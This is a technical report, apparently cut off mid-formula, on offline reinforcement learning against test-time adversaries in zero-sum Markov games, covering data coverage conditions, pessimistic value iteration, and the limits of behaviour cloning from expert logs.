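# Offline reinforcement learning against test-time adversaries when the data are incomplete

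## Learning from a fixed log, then meeting an adversary

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, acts and receives a numerical reward, and its action affects the next situation. Training adjusts the program to increase its total reward. In the usual, online form, the program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of someone else's past behavior.

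Learning from a fixed log is attractive wherever trials are expensive or dangerous. In their widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of medicine, where treatment histories of real patients already exist and no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on new patients.

The problem is harder when the trained program must face an adversary. This could be an opponent in a game or, for a robot, disturbances that in the worst case are exactly the ones that topple it. The log may already include an adversary, but it may have played badly or tried only a few of its available moves. Whether the program will hold up against a better adversary depends on how much of the possible play the log covers and how good the adversary in the log was.

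### The log and what is missing from it

A *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the joint angles and speeds of a robot. An *action* is what the learner does there. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which a state and an action lead to each possible next state. A *policy* gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over it. (Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step that passes, so that endless episodes still have a finite return.)

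The *log* is a fixed record in which each entry holds a state, the action that followed, the reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose those actions, such as a physician, an older program or a random number generator. The learner often has no information about which one it was.

To do better than the behaviour policy, a learner has to act differently from it, which requires estimating what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Levine and colleagues call these "what if" questions and see them as the central difficulty of the field. A new policy leads to new states, of which the log may hold few or no examples. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with pure imitation. Suppose a program copies an expert and errs on a fraction ε of the states in the log. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on its number of mistakes grows as εH².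 It would grow only as εH if the program could ask the expert about the states it reaches. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions equal 10 and 0.1. One mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely and the log does not show how to recover.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes matters worse, because it favours whichever estimates happen to be too high. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example. A learner must choose once between two actions whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, and each observation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains N − 1 observations of the good action and one of the bad action. The learner picks the action with the higher recorded average. The single observation of the bad action is at least 1 with a probability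 of at least 0.15, and the average for the good action falls below 1 half the time, so the learner picks the bad action in at least 7.5% of cases. A longer log does not help, because all the extra data are about the good action.

An online learner would recover from this mistake by trying the bad action again, which an offline learner cannot do. When there are many actions and each appears in the log only once or twice, it is even more likely that at least one looks very good by luck. In a problem with many steps, the error also spreads. The learner estimates the value of a state from the best action available in the next state, so one inflated estimate raises the estimates for every state that leads there.

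### Coverage, and why pessimism works for a single agent

*Coverage* means which states and actions appear in the log, and how often. (Once there is an adversary, it includes the adversary's actions too.) The usual measure is *concentrability*. For the optimal policy, write d\*(s,a) for the share of its time that it spends in state s taking action a, and dᵇ(s,a) for the share of the log's entries that show the same combination. Then

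$$C^{*} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose two combinations take up 80% and 20% of the optimal policy's time, and make up 40% and 2% of the log. The ratios are 2 and 10, so C\* = 10. If the second combination were missing from the log, C\* would be infinite.

Only the optimal policy enters this formula, so a finite C\* is called *single-policy coverage*. Older analyses required a bounded ratio for every policy the learner might consider. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that this requirement can be impractical, using a tree-shaped problem in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With A actions and H steps there are Aᴴ paths, and no log can bring the largest ratio below Aᴴ, which is about a million for two actions and twenty steps.

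What lets a learner get by with single-policy coverage is *pessimism*: valuing poorly recorded actions at a lower confidence bound instead of the average estimate. It reverses the habit of online learning, where algorithms add a bonus to uncertain actions in order to try them out. Without any way to try them out, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such a bonus merely inflates the value of actions about which the data hold little information. In the two-action example the pessimist subtracts from each average the penalty

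$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where N_a is the number of times the log shows action a, A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability of error. With δ at 5%, an action seen once loses about 3.2 points and an action seen a thousand times loses about 0.1. The bad action would now have to come out above 4 on its single showing to win, which happens roughly twice in 100,000 logs.

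The argument behind this is short. Suppose every lower bound really does lie below the true value. Let a\* be the best action, â the one with the highest lower bound, R the true values and R⁻ the lower bounds. Then

$$R(a^{*}) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^{*}) - R^{-}(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^{*}) - R^{-}(a^{*}).$$

The first step holds because â's lower bound is below its true value, and the second holds because no action has a higher lower bound than â. So the loss is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the best action. Errors about the other actions do not appear in the bound. If the best action appears often in the log, this underestimate is small, even if the log contains little about the other actions.

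The same idea carries over to problems with many steps. The algorithm in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* estimates the dynamics by counting, then computes values backwards in the ordinary way, but subtracts a penalty from each state-action combination according to how rarely the log shows it. To get within ε of the best possible return it needs a number of entries on the order of

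$$\frac{S\,C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}},$$

with S the number of states, and up to logarithmic factors no method can do with fewer in general. A log with ten times the concentrability has to be ten times as long. The number of actions does not appear at all.

Even when C\* is infinite, an algorithm can sometimes guarantee a better policy than the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie's version of the guarantee compares the learner with any policy that the log covers well, optimal or not. Suppose a log shows two actions equally often and never shows a third, better one. The pessimist misses the third action but still finds the better of the other two, and so beats a behaviour policy that alternates between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that no algorithm can guarantee anything better than the behaviour policy when C\* is infinite, which is too strong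 if it is read as a claim about every such log.

C\* depends on the optimal policy and the true dynamics, both of which are unknown in practice. The algorithm does not need the value of C\*, but anyone who wants to predict how good the result will be does.

All of this assumes that the environment hasn't changed since the log was recorded. If the learner's policy keeps to states and actions that the log covers well, a fixed environment won't push it elsewhere, except through chance events that the log also reflects. Gaps elsewhere in the log are harmless because the policy never reaches them.

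### Adding an adversary

An adversary can push a trained policy into situations that the log doesn't cover. In this report, the *protagonist* is the learner whose return we want to protect, and the *adversary* is whoever or whatever acts to lower that return. The *behaviour adversary* is the one whose actions are in the log, and the *test-time adversary* is the one present when the trained policy is used.

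The standard model is the *two-player zero-sum Markov game*. In each state both players act, and the reward and the next state depend on both actions. The protagonist receives the reward and the adversary receives its negative. In a *simultaneous-move* game, neither player sees the other's current action before choosing. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) defines the *turn-based* form as one in which the adversary chooses after seeing the protagonist's action.

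The protagonist can earn much less when the adversary moves second than when both move at once. Suppose each player shows one side of a coin, and the protagonist earns 1 if the sides match and 0 otherwise. An adversary who moves second can always mismatch, so the protagonist earns 0. If both move at once, the protagonist can toss the coin and earn ½ on average, whatever the adversary does.

The *worst-case return* of a policy is the lowest expected return that any allowed adversary can force on it. The *maximin policy* is the one for which this number is highest. In symbols, with π for the protagonist's policy and π̄ for the adversary's, the aim is

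$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\bar\pi}\; J(\pi,\bar\pi),$$

where J is the expected return when the two meet. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, set exactly this goal for a learner that has only a log. In their version the adversary may see the protagonist's action before responding.

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, so neither player can gain by switching alone. In zero-sum games, the protagonist's equilibrium policy is a maximin policy, so searching for a robust policy is equivalent to searching for an equilibrium. In the simultaneous coin game, the equilibrium is for both players to toss.

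To measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium, theorists use the *duality gap*, the total that both players could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\bar\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\bar\pi) - \min_{\bar\pi'} J(\pi,\bar\pi').$$

The gap is zero at equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If the protagonist always shows heads and the adversary tosses a coin, the protagonist can gain nothing by switching, but the adversary can push the return from ½ to 0, so the gap is ½. A small gap guarantees that the protagonist's worst-case return is close to the best achievable. A large gap does not show that the protagonist is playing badly, because the adversary's strategy may account for all of it. If the protagonist tosses a coin and the adversary always shows heads, the gap is again ½, although the protagonist's worst-case return is the best achievable. Experimental papers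 often report *exploitability* instead, which *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines as the gap divided by the number of players.

Single-policy coverage would now mean that the log covers the equilibrium pair, in which each side plays well against the other. Cui and Du proved that this is not enough, and that the log must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other (unilateral coverage). Intuitively, a policy's worst-case return depends on replies that an equilibrium opponent might never make, so the log must include data on where those replies lead.

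A learner can also choose badly when the log has full coverage. Tang and colleagues give a small game in which the protagonist has two opening actions. Against the adversary's best reply, the first yields 0 and the second yields 1. Their log contains every possible line of play, but the adversary in it replied at random, and against random replies the first action has the higher average. A learner that goes by averages picks the first action because it mistakes a weak adversary for a fixed part of the environment.

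### What can go wrong at test time

The term "adversary" covers threats that call for different defences. One is a stronger opponent, who follows the same rules as in the log but chooses actions more cleverly. Another is interference with the protagonist's actions or observations. A robot might command one motor force and produce another, or its policy might receive a false reading of the state while the true state is unchanged. Disturbed actions fit the game model directly, with the disturbance as the adversary's move, but disturbed observations fit less well because the protagonist no longer knows which state it is in.

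The dynamics may also change between recording and use, for example because a part wears out or the road gets wet. Robust methods treat even unintended changes as an adversary's choice from an *uncertainty set*, a collection of possible dynamics, and look for the policy that does best under the worst dynamics in the set. Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, distinguish this robustness from pessimism. Pessimism guards against having too little data, so its penalty shrinks as the log grows, but a longer log from the old environment cannot rule out that the new one is different.

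In all these cases, no one has tampered with the log. Tampering with the data before training is a separate problem.

### Testing gives an upper bound

Anyone who tests a policy has to pick an adversary to test it against. Since the worst-case return is a minimum over all allowed adversaries, it can never exceed the return against that particular one:

$$\min_{\bar\pi'} J(\pi,\bar\pi') \;\le\; J(\pi,\bar\pi_{\text{test}}).$$

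Testing a policy against any particular adversary gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return, up to sampling error from averaging over finitely many episodes. A bad result proves a weakness, but even after a good result, a stronger adversary might do more harm.

A stronger attacker gives a tighter bound. Once the protagonist's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary single-agent problem, which a computer can solve exactly in a small game. Two-player no-limit poker, with roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, is too large for this, so researchers train an attacker and hope that it comes close to the best one. Timbers and colleagues tested this approach on simple poker policies whose true weakness they could calculate. Against a policy that always calls, the best possible attack wins 2.33 big blinds a game, summed over both seats. Their trained attacker won 1.61, and an older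 method built on poker knowledge won 2.31. Against a policy that plays at random, the best possible attack wins 8.80, while the trained attacker won 8.71 and the older method won 5.69. A tester using only one of these attackers would have badly underestimated the weakness of one of the two policies.

A strong opponent can expose much less of a policy's weakness than an attacker designed to exploit that policy. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues pitted a weak learned policy against a near-equilibrium player. The near-equilibrium player won 0.72 a game in either seat, or 1.44 for the two together, compared with 4.78 for an exact best response. Equilibrium play protects a player from being exploited but isn't designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

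Careful papers label their numbers accordingly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on the bluffing game Liar's Poker, presents the winnings of its trained exploiter as a lower bound on what an optimal exploiter could take. In *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), on offline learning for very large groups of agents, the test procedure trains three attackers by different methods and keeps the most damaging, and the paper still calls the result a lower bound on the true exploitability. (A lower bound on the attacker's gain is the same thing as an upper bound on the protagonist's worst-case return.)

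The different kinds of evidence can therefore support different conclusions. A proof covers every allowed adversary, including those nobody has considered, but only under assumptions about the log that are hard to check. In small games, researchers can compute the exact worst case and see whether a method finds the maximin policy when the log leaves nothing out. Large games show what happens when most of the possible play is missing from the log, but the attacker is usually imperfect. Robot simulations add continuous motion and physical disturbances, but their results mostly rank methods against the particular attacks the experimenters tried.

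## Proofs about opponents: which logs allow a worst-case guarantee

Cui and Du use two small games to prove that a log must contain more than equilibrium play. In each game, the protagonist chooses Top or Bottom and the adversary chooses Left or Right. Both choose once, at the same time, and the protagonist receives the reward in the table.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | not in the log | 0.75 |

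The log contains the other three combinations equally often. The missing combination pays 0 in one game, Game 0, and 1 in the other, Game 1. The two games agree on everything the log can contain, so they produce any given log with the same probability, and more entries would not help distinguish them.

The one unrecorded payoff determines which corner is the equilibrium. In Game 0 the adversary does better with Left whatever the protagonist does, and against Left the protagonist prefers Top, so the equilibrium is Top–Left, with value 0.25. In Game 1 the protagonist does better with Bottom whatever the adversary does, and against Bottom the adversary prefers Right, so the equilibrium is the opposite corner, Bottom–Right, with value 0.75. The log contains both corners, so single-policy coverage holds in both games.

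Now suppose a learner outputs a protagonist that plays Top with probability p and an adversary that plays Left with probability q. Each player's shortfall is the amount by which its worst case is worse than the equilibrium value:

| | Game 0 | Game 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | (1 − p)/4 | the larger of p/4 and (3p − 1)/4 |
| Adversary | the larger of (1 − q)/4 and (2 − 3q)/4 | q/4 |

The protagonist's shortfalls in the two games add up to at least 1/4 for any p, and so do the adversary's. The duality gap in each game is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, so the two gaps add up to at least 1/2. No learner can therefore have a gap below 1/4 in both games. If both players mix evenly, the gap is exactly 1/4 in each.

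The first row gives the answer for the protagonist alone. The protagonist's shortfalls in the two games add up to at least 0.25, so its shortfall must be at least 0.125 in one of them. Playing each row half the time gives a shortfall of exactly 0.125 in both games.

### Three degrees of coverage

A log covers a pair of policies if every combination of time step, state, action and reply that the pair can produce has a positive probability of appearing in the log. Cui and Du compare three conditions. A one-shot game with ten actions per player and an equilibrium in which neither player randomises shows how much each condition requires.

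- *Single-strategy coverage*, their name for single-policy coverage: one combination, the equilibrium pair.
- *Unilateral coverage*: each player's equilibrium policy against every policy of the other. This is one row and one column of the payoff table, or 19 combinations.
- *Uniform coverage*: the log contains everything, all 100 combinations.

The three conditions differ less if the players randomise. In the coin game from the previous section, equilibrium play already produces all four combinations, so the conditions coincide.

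The unilateral version of concentrability takes the largest ratio over all these one-sided departures:

$$C^{*}=\max_{h,s,a,b}\;\max_{\pi,\bar\pi}\left\{\frac{d_h^{\pi^{*},\bar\pi}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\text{log}}(s,a,b)},\;\frac{d_h^{\pi,\bar\pi^{*}}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\text{log}}(s,a,b)}\right\}.$$

Here a is the protagonist's action, b is the adversary's action, and d_h is the probability of seeing a given combination at step h. Starred policies are equilibrium policies. If a game has several equilibria, Cui and Du use the one that gives the smallest C\*.

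In each of the two games, the log omits only one departure from equilibrium: the protagonist's switch to Bottom against Left in Game 0, and the adversary's switch to Left against Bottom in Game 1. The theorem therefore applies to any condition that lets a log omit even one such departure, and no algorithm can then get the duality gap below 0.25 in every game that the condition admits. Adding clearly bad actions extends the example to games with more actions, and adding steps without reward extends it to longer games.

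The paper calls unilateral coverage "minimal" in the sense that it suffices and no weaker condition does. A footnote adds that other minimal conditions may exist, because conditions are only partially ordered. If two conditions each admit logs that the other excludes, neither is weaker.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a log that lacks unilateral coverage may still be enough to solve a particular game. For example, someone who knew from the rules that Bottom–Left pays 0 could solve Game 0 from the three recorded payoffs. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) words the claim more carefully, calling the condition minimal "in the worst case". *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024), which studies tampered logs, notes that unilateral coverage is necessary even when the data are uncorrupted.

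Cui and Du remark that their example also works for turn-based games. A protagonist that knew the payoffs would still choose Top in Game 0 (0.25 instead of 0) and Bottom in Game 1 (0.75 instead of 0.25), and it still can't tell from the log which game it is playing. But randomising protects less against an adversary that sees the outcome, so the loss that the protagonist can't avoid rises from 1/8 to 1/6. It limits its loss to 1/6 by playing Top a third of the time. The duality gap that no learner can avoid falls from 1/4 to 2/9.

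### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

Cui and Du show that unilateral coverage suffices by giving an algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, that extends the penalties of single-agent pessimism to two players. It needs two sets of estimates because a cautious protagonist should assume that unfamiliar combinations give it little reward, while a cautious adversary should assume that they give the protagonist a lot. For rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps, the algorithm runs as follows.

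1. Split the log at random into H equal parts, one for each step. This keeps the estimates for one step statistically independent of the values computed for later steps, which the proof needs.
2. For each step, count how often each combination of state, action and reply appears, and estimate the dynamics from the frequencies. For combinations that never appear, set the reward to 0 and treat all next states as equally likely.
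3. Compute a penalty for each combination, $4\sqrt{H^{2}\iota/n_h(s,a,b)}$, where n_h is the count (or 1 if the count is zero) and ι = log(HSAB/δ). S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players, and δ is the accepted probability of error.
4. Start at the last step and work backwards. In each state, fill in a lower table with the estimated reward plus the lower value of the next state, minus the penalty, and never go below 0. Fill in an upper table in the same way from the upper values, adding the penalty, and never go above the largest return still possible.
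5. Solve each table as a one-shot zero-sum game. Its equilibrium value becomes the lower or upper value of the state.
6. Output the protagonist's policy from the lower tables and the adversary's policy from the upper tables.

The penalties are so large that, with ten steps, twenty states, three actions per side and δ = 0.05, a combination has to appear about 170 times before its lower estimate can rise above zero.

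When this method runs on the log with the missing payoff, with enough data that the penalties on the other three combinations vanish, the lower table has 0 at Bottom–Left. It therefore looks like Game 0, and the protagonist plays Top. The upper table has 1 there, so it looks like Game 1 and the adversary plays Right. This pair has a duality gap of 0.5 in both games, twice the gap from even mixing. But Top earns at least 0.25 in either game, and no other policy guarantees that much in both. The even mix loses less relative to the best possible play, but it guarantees only 0.125.

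### How much data the guarantee takes

Under unilateral coverage, Cui and Du show that the duality gap of this algorithm shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^{*}SABH^{5}/n}$, where n is the number of recorded episodes. A refined version improves this to

$$\text{Gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\,S\,A\,B\,H^{3}}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The refined version uses one third of the log to compute rough values with the simple algorithm. It uses another third to average those rough values over the possible next states, and the last third only to estimate the corrections to them. Its penalties also depend on how much the value of the next state really varies, where the simple version assumes the widest possible variation.

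Suppose there are 20 states, three actions per player and ten steps, and C\* is 10. Then C\*SABH³ is 1.8 million. The theorem for the refined version applies only once n reaches C\*SABH⁴, which is 18 million episodes. Its bound on the gap is then about 0.32, for returns between 0 and 10. The simple version has no such minimum, but its bound at 18 million episodes is 3.2. Halving either bound takes four times as many episodes. This is a lot of data for a toy problem, and the omitted constants increase the amount needed. However, these bounds cover the hardest games and logs that fit the description, and the gap could be much smaller in a typical case.

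Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, later replaced the product AB with the sum A + B in the discounted setting and proved that no algorithm can improve on the result by more than logarithmic factors. This reduces the factor from 9 to 6 when each side has three actions, and from 400 to 40 when each has twenty. Large action sets still weaken the guarantee through C\*, which is at least the larger of A and B. This is because the log has to divide its episodes in the opening state among all the actions a player might switch to, so with A actions at least one gets a share of 1/A or less. In turn-based games, Cui and Du's own bound loses the factor AB, because optimal play there never requires randomising.

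*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) objects that the condition is circular, because C\* depends on the equilibrium and one would have to know the equilibrium to find out whether the log is good enough to find it. Games resemble the single-agent case here, where C\* is also unknown and the algorithm doesn't need it. One step of Cui and Du's proof also partly answers the objection. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lower value that the algorithm computes for the starting state is a lower bound on the worst-case return of the protagonist's policy. This step requires a finite game, unchanged dynamics and honestly sampled data, but assumes nothing about coverage. A log with poor coverage leads to a low bound, perhaps zero. With good coverage, one can guarantee before running the algorithm that the bound will be close to the best achievable.

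### If only the protagonist has to be safe

One of the two conditions in unilateral coverage concerns the adversary's equilibrium policy. Someone who deploys a robot wants its worst-case return to be high and has no use for a well-trained adversary, so they can require only that the log cover the protagonist's maximin policy against every reply.

This turns out to be enough. Consider a one-shot game first. Let r(π,b) be the protagonist's true expected reward when it plays π and the adversary plays b, let r⁻ be the version computed from lower bounds, and let π̂ be the policy with the best worst case according to r⁻. If every lower bound is valid, then

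$$\min_b r(\hat\pi,b)\;\ge\;\min_b r^{-}(\hat\pi,b)\;\ge\;\min_b r^{-}(\pi^{*},b)\;\ge\;\min_b r(\pi^{*},b)-\max_b\big[r(\pi^{*},b)-r^{-}(\pi^{*},b)\big].$$

The first two steps repeat the single-agent argument, with worst cases in place of single values. The third holds because lowering the payoffs can't reduce the worst case of π\* by more than the largest reduction. So the protagonist loses no more than the most by which the learner underestimates the maximin policy against any one reply. As in the single-agent case, errors about other protagonist actions don't affect this bound. The bound doesn't involve the adversary's equilibrium policy either.

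For games with many steps, the corresponding inequality is already in the appendix of Cui and Du:

$$V^{*}-\min_{\bar\pi}J(\hat\pi,\bar\pi)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*},\,\bar\pi_{\text{low}}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{penalty}_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)\Big].$$

V\* is the equilibrium value, and the right-hand side is the sum of the penalties incurred when the maximin policy plays against π̄_low, the adversary's policy from the lower tables. That policy is unknown until the data are seen, so the log has to cover every reply. Cui and Du state their theorem for both players together, under full unilateral coverage. But the protagonist's half of the proof uses coverage only to bound this sum, which does not involve play between the adversary's equilibrium policy and other protagonists. The bound therefore holds for the protagonist with a smaller C\* that counts only departures by the adversary. The protagonist's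 half of the proof for the refined version has the same form.

In Game 0, for example, the log contains Top against both replies, so the one-sided condition holds although unilateral coverage fails, and the algorithm finds the maximin policy. The whole duality gap of 0.5 comes from the adversary's policy. In Game 1 the log lacks one reply to Bottom, so the condition fails, and the algorithm gets 0.25 when 0.75 was available. The two games also show that the condition can't be relaxed in general. If a log may lack even one reply to the maximin policy, both games are admissible again, and every learner loses at least 0.125 in one of them.

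The proof holds even if the behaviour adversary plays badly, because the algorithm takes the minimum over replies itself and only needs data on where each reply leads. But it needs more data when the adversary is poor. If every sequence of moves leads to a different state, and the behaviour adversary picks at random among three replies for ten steps, each sequence of replies appears on average once in 59,049 episodes. The coefficient is then at least 59,049, even if the protagonist in the log played the maximin policy throughout.

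### Logs that contain only expert play

At the other extreme, both sides in the log play an equilibrium and never make mistakes. The natural method for such logs is *behaviour cloning*, which copies the recorded action frequencies in each state. The proofs below concern imitation learning, where the log also contains no rewards.

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, such as a navigation app that sends drivers along different roads. They distinguish how well the agents do when everyone obeys from how much one agent could gain by disobeying. When everyone obeys, a perfect copy of an expert mediator does as well as the expert. But they construct a game in which an agent can gain more by disobeying the copy than by disobeying the expert, even though the copy matches the expert in every state the expert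 reaches. The difference is proportional to the length of the game. It arises because disobeying leads to a state that the expert never visited, and the log has no information about what the expert would have recommended there.

The same thing happens in zero-sum games. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) bound the duality gap of behaviour cloning by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a concentrability ratio. The ratio compares how often an opponent exploiting the cloned policy would visit each state with how often the experts did. When it is infinite, more data may not help. They construct a game in which every learner has a gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, even with unlimited expert data and full knowledge of the dynamics, because a learner can know where an action leads without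 knowing how to play once it gets there.

The follow-up *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) argues that covering the best replies to the expert is not enough for an expert log to allow a worst-case guarantee. Its example is a game with three states. In the first, the adversary chooses which of the other two comes next. The second gives no reward. In the third, the players play a version of matching pennies that slightly favours the protagonist, so an expert adversary never goes there and the log never shows how to play it. If a learner plays the third state badly, an adversary can gain by going there, though this would be a mistake against an expert.

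The idea is right, but the published payoffs don't quite support the paper's claim of a gap of at least (H − 1)/60 for every learner. With those payoffs, a protagonist that tosses a coin in the third state earns at least 0 there on average. It would have earned 0 in the second state, so the adversary gains nothing by sending it to the third state instead.

The conclusion holds again if the payoffs are changed so that, in the third state, one of the protagonist's two actions gives 0.1 per step and the other gives −1, whatever the adversary does. An expert protagonist would get 0.1 per step there, so an expert adversary still avoids that state, and the log doesn't show which action is better. A learner that picks the first action with probability p averages 1.1p − 1 per step if that action is the better one and 0.1 − 1.1p if it is the worse one. These averages add up to −0.9, so the learner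 loses at least 0.45 per step in at least one of the two versions of the game.

According to Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, behaviour cloning needs a log that covers every state that a best reply to some policy, good or bad, could reach when the other side plays like the expert. This is close to unilateral coverage, but for states. They tested the requirement on a three-by-three grid game with 72 possible states, in which two agents race to a corner. The duality gap of behaviour cloning levelled off however much expert data it received. Mixing several equilibria in the log improved the coverage and lowered that level, but not to zero.

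The gap did shrink with the paper's own algorithm, which can query the expert. The algorithm first trains policies to reach each state while the opponent plays like the expert, then records what the expert does along the way and copies it. The number of queries grows as 1/ε² for a target gap of ε, compared with 1/ε⁸ for the best earlier method. This remedy requires access to an expert, so the learner is no longer working from a fixed log.

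*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that a perfect copy of the experts is guaranteed to be an equilibrium if they visit every state, and can be badly exploitable if they don't. The exception is when each expert's strategy is *dominant*, meaning that it is a best reply to anything the others might do. An opponent then has nothing to gain by leaving the expert's strategy, even against an imperfect copy. With two players, a discount factor of 0.9 and action probabilities that differ from the experts' by a total of 0.001 on average, neither player can gain more than 0.4 by switching, on a scale that runs to 20. Contested games rarely have dominant strategies for both sides. The coin game has none, and in Game 0 only the adversary has one. For other games, the paper suggests adding weaker play to the expert data, because it can include what happens after someone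 departs from the equilibrium.

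## Proofs for large state spaces, regularised play and private information

Cui and Du's algorithm counts how often each combination of state, action and reply appears in the log, and its error bound grows with the number of states. This works in a game with twenty states, but a robot's joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count is 0 or 1 and the penalties far exceed the estimates.

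A neural network gets around this by estimating the value of unrecorded states from similar recorded ones. Theorists model the network as a *function class*, a fixed set of candidate value functions from which the learner picks one that fits the log. Error bounds then depend on the logarithm of the number of candidates rather than on the number of states, but the proofs need assumptions about the candidates. *Realisability* means the true value function is among them. *Bellman completeness* means that if the learner takes any candidate as the value of the next step and computes the value of the current step exactly, the result is also in the class. Without completeness, working backwards can introduce errors that more data doesn't remove.

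### Good value estimates can still leave the choice open

Many practical methods, such as Conservative Q-Learning, estimate Q\*(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that realisability of Q\*, Bellman completeness and single-policy coverage together are not enough to learn a good policy from a reasonable amount of data.

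Their example has a single agent, and each episode has three steps.

1. The agent chooses between two opening actions. One pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better-paying action leads to a random state in group B, and the other leads to a random state in group A.
2. Every state in group A leads to room A and every state in group B leads to room B, without any choice or reward.
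3. In the room, the agent chooses x, y or z. One of x and y is a trap that costs 2 in either room.

| | z | the safe one of x and y | the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Room B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The log contains both opening actions equally often, but only z in the rooms. The best policy takes the opening action with the higher reward and then z in room B, which earns 3/2 + Δ on average. The log covers this policy well, with C\* = 2.

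If the trap action were known, an agent could earn almost as much, 3/2, through room A, so the two openings differ by only Δ in Q\*. But the log contains no information about the trap, so a learner has to play z in both rooms to be safe. The wrong opening then earns only 1/2. Choosing the worse of two actions whose values differ by Δ normally loses Δ, but here it loses about 1.

The learner therefore needs to find out which opening leads to room B. The rewards reveal this only after about 1/Δ² observations. The log stores each step separately, so the learner can trace an opening to a room only if the same middle state turns up in two kinds of entry, which takes about √S entries for S states. The function class doesn't help either. It has only four candidates, and all of them give every middle state the value 1, because both rooms are worth 1 to an agent that plays optimally. To get within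 ε of the best return, the learner needs a number of entries on the order of at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^{2}}\right\}.$$

With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, each term in the brackets is a million. A longer version of the example gives a similar result for logs that keep whole episodes together.

This matters for games because one can add an adversary with only one action and no influence. The log then covers the protagonist's maximin policy against every reply, which was enough to protect the protagonist in a small table but is not enough here. Unilateral coverage would exclude this example because it also requires the log to cover the adversary's equilibrium policy against everything the protagonist might do, including x and y.

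### What is possible with a single agent

Liu, Snyder and Wei also give conditions under which learning does work. They split the learner's loss into the error in estimating Q\* and the difficulty of choosing a safe policy when several candidates still fit the log. In the example, completeness controls the estimation error, and the only difficulty is choosing the policy.

The choice becomes manageable if the best action beats all others by a clear margin in every state or, with continuous actions, if the value falls steeply away from the best action. Penalising departures from a reference policy also works. For estimation, completeness can be replaced by a second function class that contains the true ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the log's, or by a special structure in the environment together with a log that samples each behaviour policy twice. Any condition for the choice works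 with any condition for estimation, and seven of the nine combinations are new.

The paper also criticises a common form of pessimism, which picks the candidate function with the lowest optimal value and then takes that function's best action. Suppose two candidates fit the log, and actions x and y are worth 1 and 0 under the first, and 0.49 and 0.51 under the second. The common rule picks the second candidate, because its optimal value is lower, and plays y. If the first candidate is correct, this loses 1. A rule that compares each action's worst-case value picks x and loses at most 0.02.

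Another option is to require the class to contain the value function of every policy, not just the optimal one. Earlier work showed that single-policy coverage and completeness are then enough. This requirement can be demanding. In the example, a policy that always plays z gives group A value 0 and group B value 1, so the class would need a candidate for every way of dividing the middle states into two equal groups. The logarithm of the number of candidates then grows in proportion to the number of states, a dependence the function class was meant to avoid.

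### Games with known features, and beyond

*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each combination of state, action and reply. The value of any pair of policies is then linear in them too, so the learner must estimate only d coefficients for each step.

The algorithm works like Cui and Du's, but it estimates the lower and upper values by regression on the features instead of by counting. For a combination with feature vector φ, the penalty is

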